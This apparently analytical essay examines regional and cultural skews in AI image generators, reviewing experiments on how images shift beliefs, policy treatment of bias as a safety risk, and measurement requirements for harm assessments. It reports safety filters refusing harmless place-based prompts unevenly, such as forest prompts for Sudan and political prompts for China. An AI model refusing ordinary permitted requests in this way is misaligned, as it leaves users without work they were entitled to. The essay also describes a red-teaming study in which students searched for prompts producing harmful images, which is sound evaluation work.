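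A depiction can also wrong people without harming them. If someone lies to you and you don't believe it, they have wronged you, but you may be no worse off. Vince (2023) similarly argues in *After Objectification* that we can't infer harm just from the fact that people are treated as objects, and that such treatment seems harmful in itself because harm so often comes with it. The same could be true of stereotyped pictures, in which case we would need separate evidence of harm.

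Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, suggest looking for harm in what people think and feel. They define a representational harm as a change in someone's thoughts, feelings or emotions that could lead to physical, psychological, social or other harm to an individual. In their example, software rates an applicant as a credit risk, but the applicant still gets the loan. The applicant loses no money but may wrongly come to think less of themselves.

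They object that most definitions mention only behaviour, such as discrimination or violence, which is a sign of the harm rather than the harm itself. Their best argument is probably that many definitions also leave causation vague. If a model draws Nigerian streets as poor, the pictures might reflect an existing prejudice, add to it, or do neither, and they look the same in all three cases.

Psychologists already have questionnaires for many of the changes that Chien and Danks list, including stress, social anxiety and conflict between groups. Their list also includes considering fewer options, for example when choosing a job. *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) describes a similar effect, "aspirational harm", in which AI leaves people less able to imagine other futures. A student in Kampala who saw laboratories only in American settings might suffer this harm even if no one insulted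 Uganda.

The definition's weakness is that it relies on a prior idea of harm. Someone who learns from a picture that British houses are often brick has changed a belief, but nobody is worse off. An evaluator still has to say which changes in belief are bad and for whom.

Corvi and colleagues think that separating a system's act from its effects lets people argue about what harm is without also arguing about how to measure it. That seems useful here because someone who thinks demeaning pictures are wrong in themselves can argue from the pictures and their context, while a claim that pictures change beliefs, hurt feelings or cost people money needs evidence about people.

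### What image search does to viewers

Some of the best evidence comes from search engines. *Representativeness and face-ism*, a study of gender in image search, cites a 2015 finding by Kay that search results could shift people's estimates of the gender mix in an occupation by about 7%.

In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) searched Google Images for "person" in the main language of each of 37 countries, then repeated the search for 52 countries. Both times, the results tended to show more men in countries with more gender inequality (correlations of 0.47 and 0.50).

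They then showed 130 Americans image search results for four little-known jobs, such as peruker (a wigmaker). Nine in ten of the people pictured were men for some jobs, and half were men for others. Participants thought a woman was more likely than a man to hold the job 58% of the time after seeing balanced results, compared with 31% after mostly male results. When choosing between a male and a female applicant, they picked the woman about 24 percentage points more often after the balanced results. In two further experiments, with 137 and 128 participants, mostly female results shifted hiring judgements toward women.

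These are large effects for one look at some pictures, but the participants knew almost nothing else about the jobs. In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) used more familiar occupations and a more natural task. They asked 423 Americans to rate 22 occupations each from −1 (female) to 1 (male). One group looked up pictures of the occupations on Google Images, another looked up descriptions on Google News, and a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars.

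The image group's gender associations were 0.06 stronger on average than those of either other group, and the text group's were no stronger than the control group's. The average difference is small, but the difference was much larger for some occupations. For "model", the image group's association was −0.62 and the text group's was −0.32.

The image group also scored higher than the control group on an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to measure how readily people pair men with science and women with the arts. A significant difference remained three days later. Guilbeault and colleagues treat this result as only suggestive, partly because psychologists still argue about the test's reliability.

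### Experiments with generated images

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, used Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers, 85% of which showed white men. Participants looked at photographs of six people (a man and a woman from each of three racial groups) and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. After doing this 100 times, they saw the generated pictures, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, and then repeated the first task.

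Participants' choice of white men rose from 32% to 38%. In a control group that saw abstract patterns, it fell from 28% to 27%. The difference between the groups was moderate, at 0.46 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). The experiment had only 100 participants, but a follow-up gave the same result.

Of these experiments, one in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* comes closest to testing regional flattening. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) had noticed that Stable Diffusion XL gave nearly all Middle Eastern men beards and traditional dress. They showed Americans six pictures of bearded Middle Eastern men and asked what percentage of Middle Eastern men have beards. Other participants saw six men with varied facial hair, and 135 more answered without seeing any pictures. A parallel experiment asked about head coverings among Middle Eastern women, and two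 others asked about the race or gender of people in various jobs.

Uniform pictures increased bias, compared with no pictures, in three of the four experiments, including both Middle Eastern ones. The exception was the question about race and jobs. Varied pictures reduced bias in all four. Participants who thought an artist had made the pictures responded much like those who knew that an AI had. AlDahoul and colleagues planned samples of 135, enough to detect a medium effect (a *d* of 0.5).

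Participants had to describe each man's facial hair before giving an estimate, so many could probably guess what the experiment was about. Also, a higher estimate counts as bias only if the original estimate wasn't too low. If pictures of women in headscarves bring viewers' estimates closer to the true share of Middle Eastern women who wear them, those viewers are better informed, even if the pictures have other problems.

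In *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias*, Sim, Brigham and colleagues (2025) got weaker results from a larger sample. Across three studies, 1,881 Americans tried what they thought was a new image generator. Most saw four pictures for each of 12 jobs, such as physicist and nurse, and then took an implicit association test that measures how readily people pair men with brilliance. The table gives the average scores, and a higher score means a stronger association.

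| Pictures of people in each job | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four fit the gender stereotype | 0.18 | not tested | not tested |
| At least three of four fit it | 0.15 | not tested | not tested |
| Two women and two men | 0.22 | not tested | 0.17 |
| All four reverse the stereotype | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Pictures of objects only | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| No pictures at all | not tested | 0.18 | not tested |

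Stereotyped pictures didn't raise the score. Pictures that reversed the stereotype lowered it in Study 1 (*d* = 0.29). In Study 2 the drop was significant only compared with people who had seen no pictures, and in Study 3 there was no drop. Sim and colleagues suggest that a few minutes of stereotyped pictures may not be enough to strengthen an association that is already strong. They also chose sample sizes to detect a *d* of 0.30, so they could have missed a smaller effect.

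The two sets of results are consistent if pictures mostly change beliefs about what they show. Glickman and Sharot showed people managers and asked about managers. Sim and colleagues showed people physicists and nurses but tested ideas about brilliance, which are less directly related to the pictures.

### From people to places

None of these experiments showed participants a house, a street or a kitchen, so applying their results to such images relies on analogy. The analogy is strongest when viewers know little about what is pictured. Someone in Ohio who has never seen a kitchen in Lagos is in much the same position as someone who has never heard of a peruker (a wigmaker), so twenty similar pictures might well shape their idea of a Lagos kitchen.

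The comparison between jobs and kitchens is weaker when it comes to consequences. A skewed idea of who becomes a peruker (a wigmaker) led directly to a skewed choice between two applicants. A false belief about Nigerian kitchens could affect how someone treats a Nigerian colleague or where they go on holiday, or it could have no effect.

The experiments also resemble flattening more than a default, because participants saw the pictures with a label, such as "peruker" or "Middle Eastern men". When a model draws an American room for "a kitchen", the picture has no national label. Viewers may form no beliefs about Nigeria from it, but they might come to think of American kitchens as normal. To test this, an experimenter would have to ask people what they expect kitchens in general to look like.

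### What users report

Skewed images can harm a user without changing anyone else's beliefs. *I don't see myself represented here at all* (2024) examines how people of different genders and nationalities experience Stable Diffusion's outputs. The complaint in its title would be a harm on Chien and Danks's definition if the experience left someone feeling worse about themselves, even if nobody else saw the picture. The same applies to the experience of the Rohingya man in *Back to the Communities* who had tried almost every AI platform. Such reports are good evidence of how particular people feel, but they can't show how common the feeling is.

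Users outside the default also have to do more work. The survey by Basu and colleagues is indirect evidence, since naming the country in the prompt raised ratings far more in Japan than in the United States. Even when prompts named the country, 14 of the 27 countries scored between 3 and 3.5 out of 5.

The survey's participants rated finished pictures and didn't type any prompts, so the ratings can't show how many attempts or minutes the extra work takes. Companies could learn this by checking their own records for how often users in each country reword a prompt.

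Prompt revision probably makes skewed images harder for users to correct. Urman and colleagues note that commercial systems show the rewritten prompt to developers who use the API but not to people who use the website, and that users typically can't turn the rewriting off. A website user in Cairo who keeps getting pyramids may never see that the system added a word to the prompt that produces them.

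Users disagree about whether and how to remove a skew. Sim and colleagues asked participants in Study 3 how a generator should show women and men at work. The most popular answer was to match the real proportions (44%), followed by showing equal numbers (32%). Another 18% said it didn't matter. Only 1.3% wanted the real gaps exaggerated, which is what Stable Diffusion XL did with software developers. Women made up 2% of its pictures, but about 20% of US software developers.

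### Aid campaigns and advertising

Generated pictures also reach people who never use an image generator. A charity that needs a picture of a clinic in Nigeria can make one in seconds, and donors may assume it represents the country fairly. Urman and colleagues list work by Alenichev and colleagues (2026) among the studies that document cultural misrepresentation in generated images, and *GeoDiv* found that several models tended to draw Nigeria as poor. This is fairly good evidence that a campaign could easily end up with a skewed picture.

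There is much less evidence about how the pictures affect donors. Donors might think less of Nigerians, or give more money, or both. The experiment on Middle Eastern men suggests that a set of pictures could change donors' beliefs, but it didn't involve poverty, illness or a request for money.

Generated pictures may also have an advantage over the photographs they replace, because a picture of an invented patient doesn't expose a real patient. Bell (2025), in *Wronging Persons through Photographs*, observes that people often feel wronged when someone takes or circulates a photograph of them. A generated picture could still misrepresent patients as a group.

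In advertising, a person usually chooses which picture to publish and could reject the stereotypes. *Stereotypes in Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content* (Gao, Xia and Zhong, 2025) tested how well people do this in five experiments with 2,994 American adults. People made fewer biased choices when fewer of the options were stereotypes, but awareness of the problem didn't stop them from choosing harmless stereotypes. The experiments concerned sex and race, but a travel agency choosing among four pictures of Switzerland could easily pick the stereotypical chalet.

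There is only weak evidence that skewed images have hurt tourism. The Ugandan participant who predicted that generated pictures would put visitors off may be right, but the prediction needs testing. A travel company could show customers either generated or real pictures of Kampala and compare how many in each group book a trip. If the generated pictures led to fewer bookings, hotels and guides there would lose income, which would be an allocative harm.

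### Generated pictures as training data

Developers may train new models on pictures that older models made, which could make a skew worse. Glickman and Sharot demonstrated this kind of loop with a model that classifies faces. Fifty people judged whether sets of faces looked more sad or more happy, and called 53% of the sets sad when the true figure was 50%. A model trained on their answers classified 65% of new sets as sad. Other people then worked with that model, and their share of "sad" answers rose from 50% to 56% on average, and to 61% by the end.

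The model amplified the tilt in its training labels more when the labels were less informative. It reproduced a tilt of three percentage points when the labels were otherwise accurate, but called every set sad when the labels were random with the same tilt. If image generators behave similarly, a regional skew might grow fastest for subjects whose captions give little information about place, such as kitchens. But a generator is a very different kind of model, and this experiment didn't test one.

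A generator's images can also be less skewed than its training data. AlDahoul and colleagues found that white people made up 63% of the faces in a sample of Stable Diffusion XL's training data but 47% of the faces it generated for "a photo of a person". The share of men rose from about half to 65%. Training on those outputs could therefore reduce the racial skew but increase the gender skew.

The result also depends on how much of the new training set is generated. Suppose half of the real kitchen pictures on the web are American, and a model draws American kitchens 70% of the time. If a tenth of the next training set is generated, its American share is 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 70% = 52%. If half of the set is generated, the share is 60%. The loop is a reasonable worry, but for images of places, it is unknown how large the effect is or whether it increases or reduces the skew.

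### Who actually sees the pictures?

A picture can't change people's beliefs unless they see it. The images made for *GeoDiv*, for example, were examined mostly by software, so they can have had very little effect on the public's idea of Nigeria. If demeaning pictures are wrong in themselves, it matters less whether anyone sees them, though it's still hard to say who is insulted by a picture nobody has seen.

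Glickman and Sharot cite estimates that 15 billion AI-generated images were circulating online and that people look at an image on a phone for an average of 1.7 seconds. Their experiment suggests that many glances this short can change a judgement. But we can't tell from the total how many of the images show a run-down street in Lagos, who saw them, or what else those people knew about the city.

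Test prompts may also differ from real ones. Researchers type "a kitchen" because it leaves almost everything open. Someone designing a menu might type "a small Thai restaurant kitchen at night, steam, warm light", which leaves less for the model to fill in. People also delete pictures they don't like, so published pictures aren't a random sample of a model's output. They could be better than the test results if users throw out the stereotypes, or worse if users keep the most exotic picture from each batch.

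Repeated exposure might turn a small effect into a larger one. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, people estimated what share of the dots on a screen were moving right, alongside an algorithm that exaggerated the share. The longer they worked with it, the more biased their own estimates became. People also thought an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two had influenced them equally. Asking viewers whether generated pictures have affected them is therefore probably a poor way to find out.

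Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. In the first two studies by Sim and colleagues, more frequent users of image generators expressed more sexist views. The generators may have contributed to those views, or people with such views may use them more.

Even a small effect could matter if enough people see the pictures. Chien and Danks give the example of a slight drop in each person's likelihood of applying for a job, which may not be worth acting on for any one person but could add up to far fewer applications from the group. Conversely, if a picture discourages one person from applying at all, that person loses a real opportunity, even though the group's average barely moves.

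## Are regional and cultural defaults a safety problem?

In AI policy and research, "safety" has a broad sense and a narrow one. In the broad sense, a safe system doesn't harm people, and harm can include insulting them or leaving them out. In the narrow sense, safety concerns severe or catastrophic outcomes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. A picture that demeans Ugandans could be a safety problem in the broad sense but hardly in the narrow one. The choice of definition matters in practice because companies often decide what to test before a release, and what to publish about it, by asking whether something is a safety risk.

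### Where official documents put bias

NIST, the US standards agency, comes closest to the broad sense. Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) lists 12 risks of generative AI, including "harmful bias or homogenization". Homogenisation means that outputs are too uniform, which is close to flattening. NIST also matches each risk with qualities of trustworthy AI. It matches ten of the 12, including environmental impacts, with "safe", but not bias or intellectual property. However, it also lists stereotyping content under dangerous, violent or hateful content, which it does match with "safe", so a demeaning picture of a street in Lagos could go under either heading. NIST's own examples of biased image generators concern women, racial minorities and disabled people, not places.

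The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks drawn from published frameworks, makes a similar split. It lists misrepresentation under "discrimination and toxicity" and AI system safety under a separate heading.

NIST left out speculative risks from future systems and kept to risks with existing evidence. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) does nearly the opposite, concentrating on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The 2025 edition covered bias, but the 2026 edition has no chapter on it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues narrowed the scope partly to complement other bodies, including a new UN scientific panel, so the omission doesn't mean they consider bias harmless. In one of the forewords, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, ties AI safety in the Global South to inclusion, so even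 the report's supporters don't all use "safety" in the narrow sense.

### How bias became optional in Europe

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risks". Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lists "harmful bias and discrimination with risks to individuals, communities or societies" among those risks.

Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act, and the code's drafters gave bias less and less weight. The first draft included a risk related to discrimination, which the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) asked the drafters to expand. By March 2025, the third draft had moved bias to a list of optional risks. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) attributes the move to a narrow reading of the Act, under which a risk counts only if a model's most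 advanced capabilities cause it. Regional defaults would fail that test however harmful they were, because much weaker models have them too.

Two letters objected to the draft that month. In a joint letter that CDT (2025) published, civil society groups complained that the draft included fundamental rights only "on an informational basis" and that it departed from the international scientific report on AI safety, which at that time recognised such risks. The *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the EU's technology commissioner, argued that once a model counts as posing systemic risk, its provider must assess all such risks, with no further test of severity.

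The final *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) requires providers always to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offences; and harmful manipulation. Providers must also look for other risks, and ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that analysed the code, notes that the types to consider include risks to fundamental rights and societal well-being. *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the law firm BCLP, lists discriminatory bias among the model tendencies that can lead to a systemic risk. A company could therefore assess cultural harms under the code, but it would first have to decide for itself that they were systemic.

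Many image generators may fall outside the chapter. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, its chairs say it applies to providers of the most advanced models on the EU market, such as OpenAI's o3. It covers those models rather than AI systems, though it asks providers to take context into account, so it fits poorly when a skew comes from a separate prompt-revision step.

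### What system cards measure

A system card is a developer's published account of how it tested a system and what risks it found. OpenAI reports bias in its cards for image models, but mostly measures it in how the images depict people. For its March 2025 card on image generation in GPT-4o, it measured the variety of gender, race and skin tone among the people in generated images. The DALL·E 3 card noted a generally Western point of view but gave no figure for it.

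These measures would miss the American-looking park in DALL·E 3's multiracial family picnic. With little effort, a developer could add a rough test by generating a few hundred images of kitchens, streets and weddings and publishing the share that appear to be set in each country. The results wouldn't show harm, but readers could see whether the skew had changed since the last model.

### What testers in Ghana, Nigeria and India found

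The best case for calling these defaults a safety problem comes from *Going PLACES*, which Google DeepMind and its partners presented at the FAccT conference on fairness in 2026. The researchers worked with universities in Cape Coast (Ghana), Kano (Nigeria), and Mangalore and Phagwara (India). They chose cities outside the capitals and, in India, away from the biggest urban centres, because safety testing usually overlooks people there.

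Over 12 weeks, students looked for ordinary-seeming requests that produced harmful images. Each request returned 12 images from a mix of models. The students flagged harmful ones and described the harm, and lecturers checked the submissions. The resulting dataset, PLACES, contains 26,139 pairs of a prompt and a flagged image.

The form offered four types of harm: sexual content, violence, hate or harassment, and stereotypes or bias. Students chose stereotypes or bias most often. They could also choose "other" and explain in their own words, and some of the most original findings come from these explanations.

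Many of the examples show what the researchers call normative dissonance, a mismatch between the harms in safety guidelines and what a community considers wrong. A tester in California would probably not have flagged these images. Some showed people wearing sandals in a temple. Another showed an Indian child shaking hands with an older person, when the student expected the child to touch the elder's feet. In Ghana, students objected to a man waving with his left hand and to Ga fishermen working on a Tuesday, which is taboo. At a workshop in Nigeria, some participants considered a picture of a cat's eye harmful because of a local association between cats and witchcraft.

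Only some of these failures are defaults. The model added the handshake and the left hand without being asked. But in many of the religious cases, the student had asked for the forbidden act, so the objection was that the model hadn't refused to draw it.

Some failures were more like errors. For example, a request for an Ewe surgeon (the Ewe are a people of Ghana and neighbouring countries) produced an image of a white man operating on a sheep.

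Other defaults might worry even someone who defines safety narrowly. Models associated Pakistani men and Kashmiris with violence, and in one case added guns to a scene in Kashmir though the prompt hadn't mentioned weapons. Where groups are already in conflict, a steady supply of such pictures could plausibly make violence more likely, though the study didn't test this.

### Would existing safety tools catch these images?

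The researchers ran the flagged images through ShieldGemma 2, a classifier that looks for violence, sexual content and dangerous content. It rated 55.5% of them safe.

| Harm the student chose | Rated safe by the classifier |
|---|---|
| Violent or graphic | 48.8% |
| Stereotypes or bias | 50.0% |
| Other | 51.2% |
| Hate or harassment | 55.9% |
| Sexually explicit | 85.5% |

The classifier has no category for stereotypes, so it's surprising that it rated half of the stereotyped images unsafe. It did worst on sexual content, even though it has a category for that. Perhaps it misses a lot of sexual content, or perhaps the students had a lower threshold for calling an image explicit. The results show that the students and the classifier often disagreed, but not that the classifier is especially bad at judging cultural content.

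The total of 26,139 also doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would see a failure, because students were searching for failures and the universities in Ghana and Nigeria paid them per prompt. The models, which included Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Imagen 2, were old by 2026. The researchers acknowledge that university students are likely to be younger, better educated and more exposed to Western media than other people in their regions. Nigerian students wrote so few explanations that the researchers left them out of the analysis of new harms.

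PLACES tests whether local participants add anything by comparing its prompts with those from Adversarial Nibbler, an earlier online challenge that used the same kind of form and drew an estimated 57% of its participants from North America. Only 83 prompts appear in both sets, but this is weak evidence that local participants contributed something new, because people rarely type the same sentence. Prompts in the online challenge were more likely to mention something specific to a culture (74%, compared with 58% in PLACES), but the local prompts covered a wider range of topics, including food, ritual and social life. The comparison is also unreliable because one person wrote many of the online prompts that had no counterpart in PLACES.

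The examples are therefore better evidence than the totals. They show that people in these places notice things that standard guidelines leave out, but they don't show how common those things are.

### When filters refuse harmless requests

Safety filters can also fail users by blocking harmless requests. In the study by Liu and colleagues, OpenAI's safety system blocked five forest prompts, those for Sudan, South Sudan, Eritrea, and the British and US Virgin Islands. The word "virgin" may have triggered a filter for sexual content, but that can't explain the three African countries. Perhaps the system associated their names with war.

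Urman and colleagues audited prompt revision and found that DALL·E 3's refusal rate for political prompts differed widely between contexts. In early 2025, the model refused 72% of these prompts for China, 66% for Taiwan, 52% for Ukraine (with prompts in Ukrainian) and 50% for Russia, but less than 17% for English-speaking contexts.

The subjects were the same everywhere, so the difference isn't due to more provocative requests about some places. Taiwan's high rate also suggests that the system wasn't just avoiding authoritarian governments. But there were only 20 political subjects for each context, and the prompts were in local languages, so the filter may have reacted to Chinese or Ukrainian text as well as to place names.

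The unevenness is avoidable. GPT Image 1.5 refused no more than 20% of prompts in any subject area, with no major skew between contexts, and Imagen refused none. But refusing nothing isn't necessarily better if some of the prompts produce demeaning pictures.

These refusals complicate the case for the safety label, because companies often respond to unsafe content by blocking it. Blocking makes sense for a request that nobody should fulfil. But if a model often draws Lagos as a slum, refusing to draw Lagos would probably leave the people who complained about the demeaning pictures worse off, because the model would then produce no pictures of the city at all.

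Images that break cultural norms raise a further problem, because people in the same place may disagree about them. A participant in PLACES flagged a scene of Christians singing carols outside a mosque in Hyderabad, but other people there might like it, so blocking the picture would favor one side. *Going PLACES* leaves open how a model should respond in such cases. For a handshake or a left-handed wave, it is usually better to draw something else, which requires a better model rather than a stricter filter.

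### Does the safety label hide how serious a harm is?

People who prefer the narrow sense of "safety" can argue that using one word for such different harms hides how bad each one is. If a company averaged its tests for weapons and for depictions of kitchens into one safety score, it could raise the score by improving only the kitchens. Safety teams also have limited time, and working on images of sandals in temples leaves less of it for preventing cyberattacks.

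CDT's 2024 comments on the EU code call that order of priorities "backwards" because it puts speculative risks ahead of harms that are already happening. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, similarly warns in *EU AI Act*, its comments on the same draft, that risks with better recent evidence may get too few resources.

This argument has become weaker for some of the disputed risks. For example, Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence that attackers use AI in real cyberattacks. The argument also applies better to discrimination in general than to regional defaults. When a biased system helps decide who gets a job, the loss to the applicant is fairly clear. There is much less direct evidence that skewed pictures of places harm people, so the fact that these defaults already exist is not enough to make them a priority.

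Harms grouped under a broad label can still be distinguished by severity. NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. One list can include a rare catastrophe and a common insult if each has its own estimate. For regional defaults, though, nobody has good estimates of either the likelihood or the consequences.

NIST also points out that a harm makes things worse than a baseline, and that people may disagree about the baseline when the harm is a gap between groups. It therefore uses examples in which someone ends up worse off than they would have been without an AI system. By that standard, a designer in Osaka who gets a picture of an American kitchen has probably lost only a little time, since she can still find a picture the way she did before. A Kashmiri man could be much worse off if new pictures present him as a gunman.

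The strongest reply to the severity objection is that judgments of severity also depend on where people live. If most testers live in a few countries, safety testing will have a regional default of its own, because the list of serious harms will reflect what people there fear, and other people's concerns will look like local exceptions.

That is a very good reason to test in more places, even for someone who accepts only the narrow sense of safety. A tester in London may not recognize a symbol that threatens an ethnic group in Kano, and would then approve a picture that encourages violence. But it is a weaker reason to call every breach of custom a safety failure. One of the flagged images in Punjab showed a broken mirror, which people there may consider unlucky but not dangerous.

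A developer could hire local testers for its existing safety categories and separately publish the results on customs, defaults and flattening, with an estimate of each problem's severity. Local testers would have to help make those estimates, or the scoring would repeat the old default. The main danger of separate reporting is that nobody produces the results on customs, defaults and flattening. The international report leaves bias to other bodies, and the EU code largely leaves it to each company's judgement, so a developer could follow both without ever checking what its model draws for "a kitchen".

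## What must an evaluation measure to count as a harm assessment?

A developer that checks what its model draws for "a kitchen" can measure a skew, such as the share of kitchens that look American. A harm assessment must also establish who is worse off, how, how badly and on what evidence. Social scientists have long had to connect numbers with ideas because they study things that nobody can observe directly, such as ideology and democracy. Their methods cover much of what a harm assessment needs, but they can't determine how bad a harm must be before someone should act on it.

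### From an idea to a score

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes a score that didn't measure what it was supposed to. Software in the US health system selects patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. The places should go to the patients with the greatest need, but need is hard to measure, so many of these models predict the cost of each patient's care instead. Black patients had cost less in the past than white patients with similar needs because they had less access to care. Obermeyer and colleagues found that only 18% of the patients selected by one such model were Black. Predicting cost more accurately wouldn't have helped, because the model would still not have been measuring need.

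Counting American kitchens carries a similar risk. The count may be correct, but an evaluator who reports it as the amount of harm is using it in place of a measurement nobody has made.

*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) divides measurement into four levels, which make this kind of substitution easier to spot. The examples in the table concern a teacher in Kenya who uses an image generator to illustrate lessons.

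| Level | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people might mean by the idea | American-looking pictures are bad for teachers elsewhere |
| Systematised concept | An explicit definition, tied to things one can observe | Because of the default, the teacher less often gets a usable picture within three attempts |
| Instrument | The procedure that produces the scores | Real lesson tasks, a log of attempts and a question about whether the picture is usable |
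| Measurements | The scores themselves | The teacher got a usable picture in seven tasks out of ten |

Wallach and colleagues think AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to the measurement instrument. Their examples are StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotypes in language models. Both define a stereotype only in general terms, so the paid workers who helped build them had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation counts. In a test of images, the same vagueness could lead one rater to flag a picture of a brick house in Britain as a stereotype and another to accept it.

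Writing the definition down separately also lets more people challenge it. A Kenyan teacher may have no comments on a classifier's code but could still point out that three attempts is too many for someone who pays for mobile data.

### Checking what a score means

Construct validity is how well a measure captures the concept it is said to measure. Jacobs and Wallach treat it as a matter of degree, and evaluators support it with several kinds of evidence. The last column of the table shows where each check is most useful, though a bad result can come from a fault in the definition, the instrument or both.

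| Kind of validity | Question to ask | Mainly checks |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Does this look reasonable to people who know the subject? | Definition and instrument |
| Content | Does the definition cover the important parts of the harm, and does the instrument follow the definition? | Definition and instrument |
| Convergent | Do the scores agree with another measure that researchers have already validated? | Instrument |
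| Discriminant | Do the scores really follow something else, such as picture quality? | Instrument |
| Predictive | Do the scores predict related behaviour, such as how often users retype a prompt? | Scores |
| Hypothesis | Do the scores support what researchers already know about the concept? | Scores |
| Consequential | What happens when people use the scores? | The whole process |

Studies of regional defaults already contain some of this evidence. In the survey by Basu and colleagues, when the prompt named no country, ratings of how well Stable Diffusion's images reflected people's surroundings correlated at 0.62 with ratings of how realistic the images looked. This is a problem for discriminant validity, because a low rating for reflecting surroundings could partly mean that the image looked fake. Urman and colleagues checked whether their markedness score merely followed the length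 of the rewritten prompts and found almost no relationship (−0.03).

A measure can also be valid for one purpose and not for another. When Basu and colleagues' participants rated DALL·E 2's images higher with the country named than without it, scores from the caption-matching model CLIP agreed with them 98.7% of the time. Yet CLIP did little better than chance at identifying which of two images was more representative. It might be adequate for checking that a place name has some effect, but not for ranking models.

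Agreement between two measures proves little if both have the same flaw. Jacobs and Wallach point out that scores for the risk of reoffending would probably agree if they all used arrests to stand in for crimes. Two automatic scores built on CLIP could likewise give similar but wrong results for Kenya. *GeoDiv* makes a more useful comparison, between its own scores and the Vendi score, which measures visual variety. Its score for the variety of objects had a correlation of 0.56 with the Vendi score, but its score for variety in how well maintained things look had a correlation of only 0.06. This is roughly what one would hope for, since a set of cars can all be worn out and still be visually varied.

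Scores should also be reliable, meaning they stay much the same when nothing relevant has changed. Jacobs and Wallach mention a New York teacher with 26 years' experience whose official effectiveness score was 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. An evaluator can test reliability by generating new images from the same prompts and comparing their scores with those of the first set.

Consequences are the least familiar item on the list. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of a kitchen designer who sets the height of the counter from a client's standing height. The measurement is accurate, but the counter is no use to a client in a wheelchair. Participants in *Back to the Communities* worried that companies could rig assessments of cultural sensitivity by relying on numbers that don't reflect how communities feel. Evaluation can also be hard on the evaluators. *Going PLACES* paid for access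 to a counsellor for the students in Punjab who were searching for harmful images, and about 39% of them used it.

### Nine requirements

Measurement theory explains how to check a score. To call the result a harm assessment, an evaluator also needs an account of what makes a skew bad for someone and what to do about it. Together these give nine requirements:

1. A claim that names who is worse off and in what way. "The model is biased against Africa" is too vague to test.
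2. Prompts like those that the people in the claim use. Wallach and colleagues distinguish typical use from adversarial use, in which testers try to make a system fail. Adversarial prompts help developers find faults, but they can't show how often ordinary users meet them.
3. The deployed system, including any step that rewrites the prompt, because that is what users get.
4. A reference distribution, with reasons for choosing it, if the claim is that some place appears too often or too rarely.
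5. Judgements by people from the place that the images depict or leave out.
6. Evidence that the images affect someone, or an argument that the depiction wrongs people whatever its effects. An evaluator who chooses the argument should say so, since readers may accept the measurements and reject the argument.
7. An estimate of severity and spread. These need separate figures, because a small loss to a million people and a large loss to ten call for different responses.
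8. The cost of the remedy, including what it does to people who were happy with the system before.
9. A threshold for action, fixed before anyone sees the results.

The threshold for harm is easy to leave out because an evaluation can seem complete without it. But almost any skew can look either alarming or trivial once it has been measured, and a company that audits itself has an obvious reason to treat it as trivial.

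### A test case: Kenyan teachers

Suppose an auditor wants to test the claim that a US default disadvantages Kenyan teachers making classroom pictures. Existing surveys don't have the data to do this. Basu and colleagues received only three responses from Kenya and had to exclude the country. *Exposing Blindspots* included Kenyan raters, but they judged edited images and did not assess whether a picture would work in a lesson. The figures in the rest of this example are hypothetical.

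An evaluation can test whether the default disadvantages Kenyan teachers by comparing those who use the ordinary system with those who use a version without the default. This is a better comparison than one with American teachers, who may also have faster connections, more practice with the tools and a different curriculum.

The auditor first asks teachers for the prompts behind pictures they have recently made or wanted, then takes 20 common nouns, such as "a market" and "a bus", from the prompts that name no place. Old prompts can mislead because, as Wallach and colleagues note, what users type depends on what the system has shown them before. Teachers who have learnt to add "in Kenya" every time will seem unaffected by the default, even though they are working around it. The auditor should therefore also collect prompts from new users and ask experienced users why they name the country.

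An auditor can also get the reference from the teachers, by asking a hundred of them what setting they had in mind. Suppose they want an American setting for 5% of these pictures and don't mind the setting for another 25%. A system that served them well would then draw an American setting no more than 30% of the time.

### How many pictures are enough?

The auditor generates 20 images for each of the 20 nouns. If half of the 400 images look American and each image is independent of the others, the 95% margin of error is about ±4.9 percentage points. But images of the same noun tend to resemble each other. If nearly every school bus is yellow and American, the twentieth bus adds little information. The margin of error is

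1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*) / *n* × (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)]

where *p* is the American share, *n* is the number of images, *m* is the number of images per noun and *r* is the correlation between images of the same noun. With a correlation of 0.3, the last part of the formula is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. The 400 images then carry about as much information as 60 independent ones, and the margin grows to about ±12.7 points.

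| Nouns | Images per noun | Total images | Margin at 50%, with a correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 400 | ±12.7 points |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | ±12.1 points |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | ±9.4 points |
| 100 | 4 | 400 | ±6.8 points |

Generating five times as many images of the same nouns barely improves precision, but spreading the original 400 images over more nouns improves it a lot. An evaluation with thousands of images from a handful of prompts may therefore be much less precise than its image count suggests.

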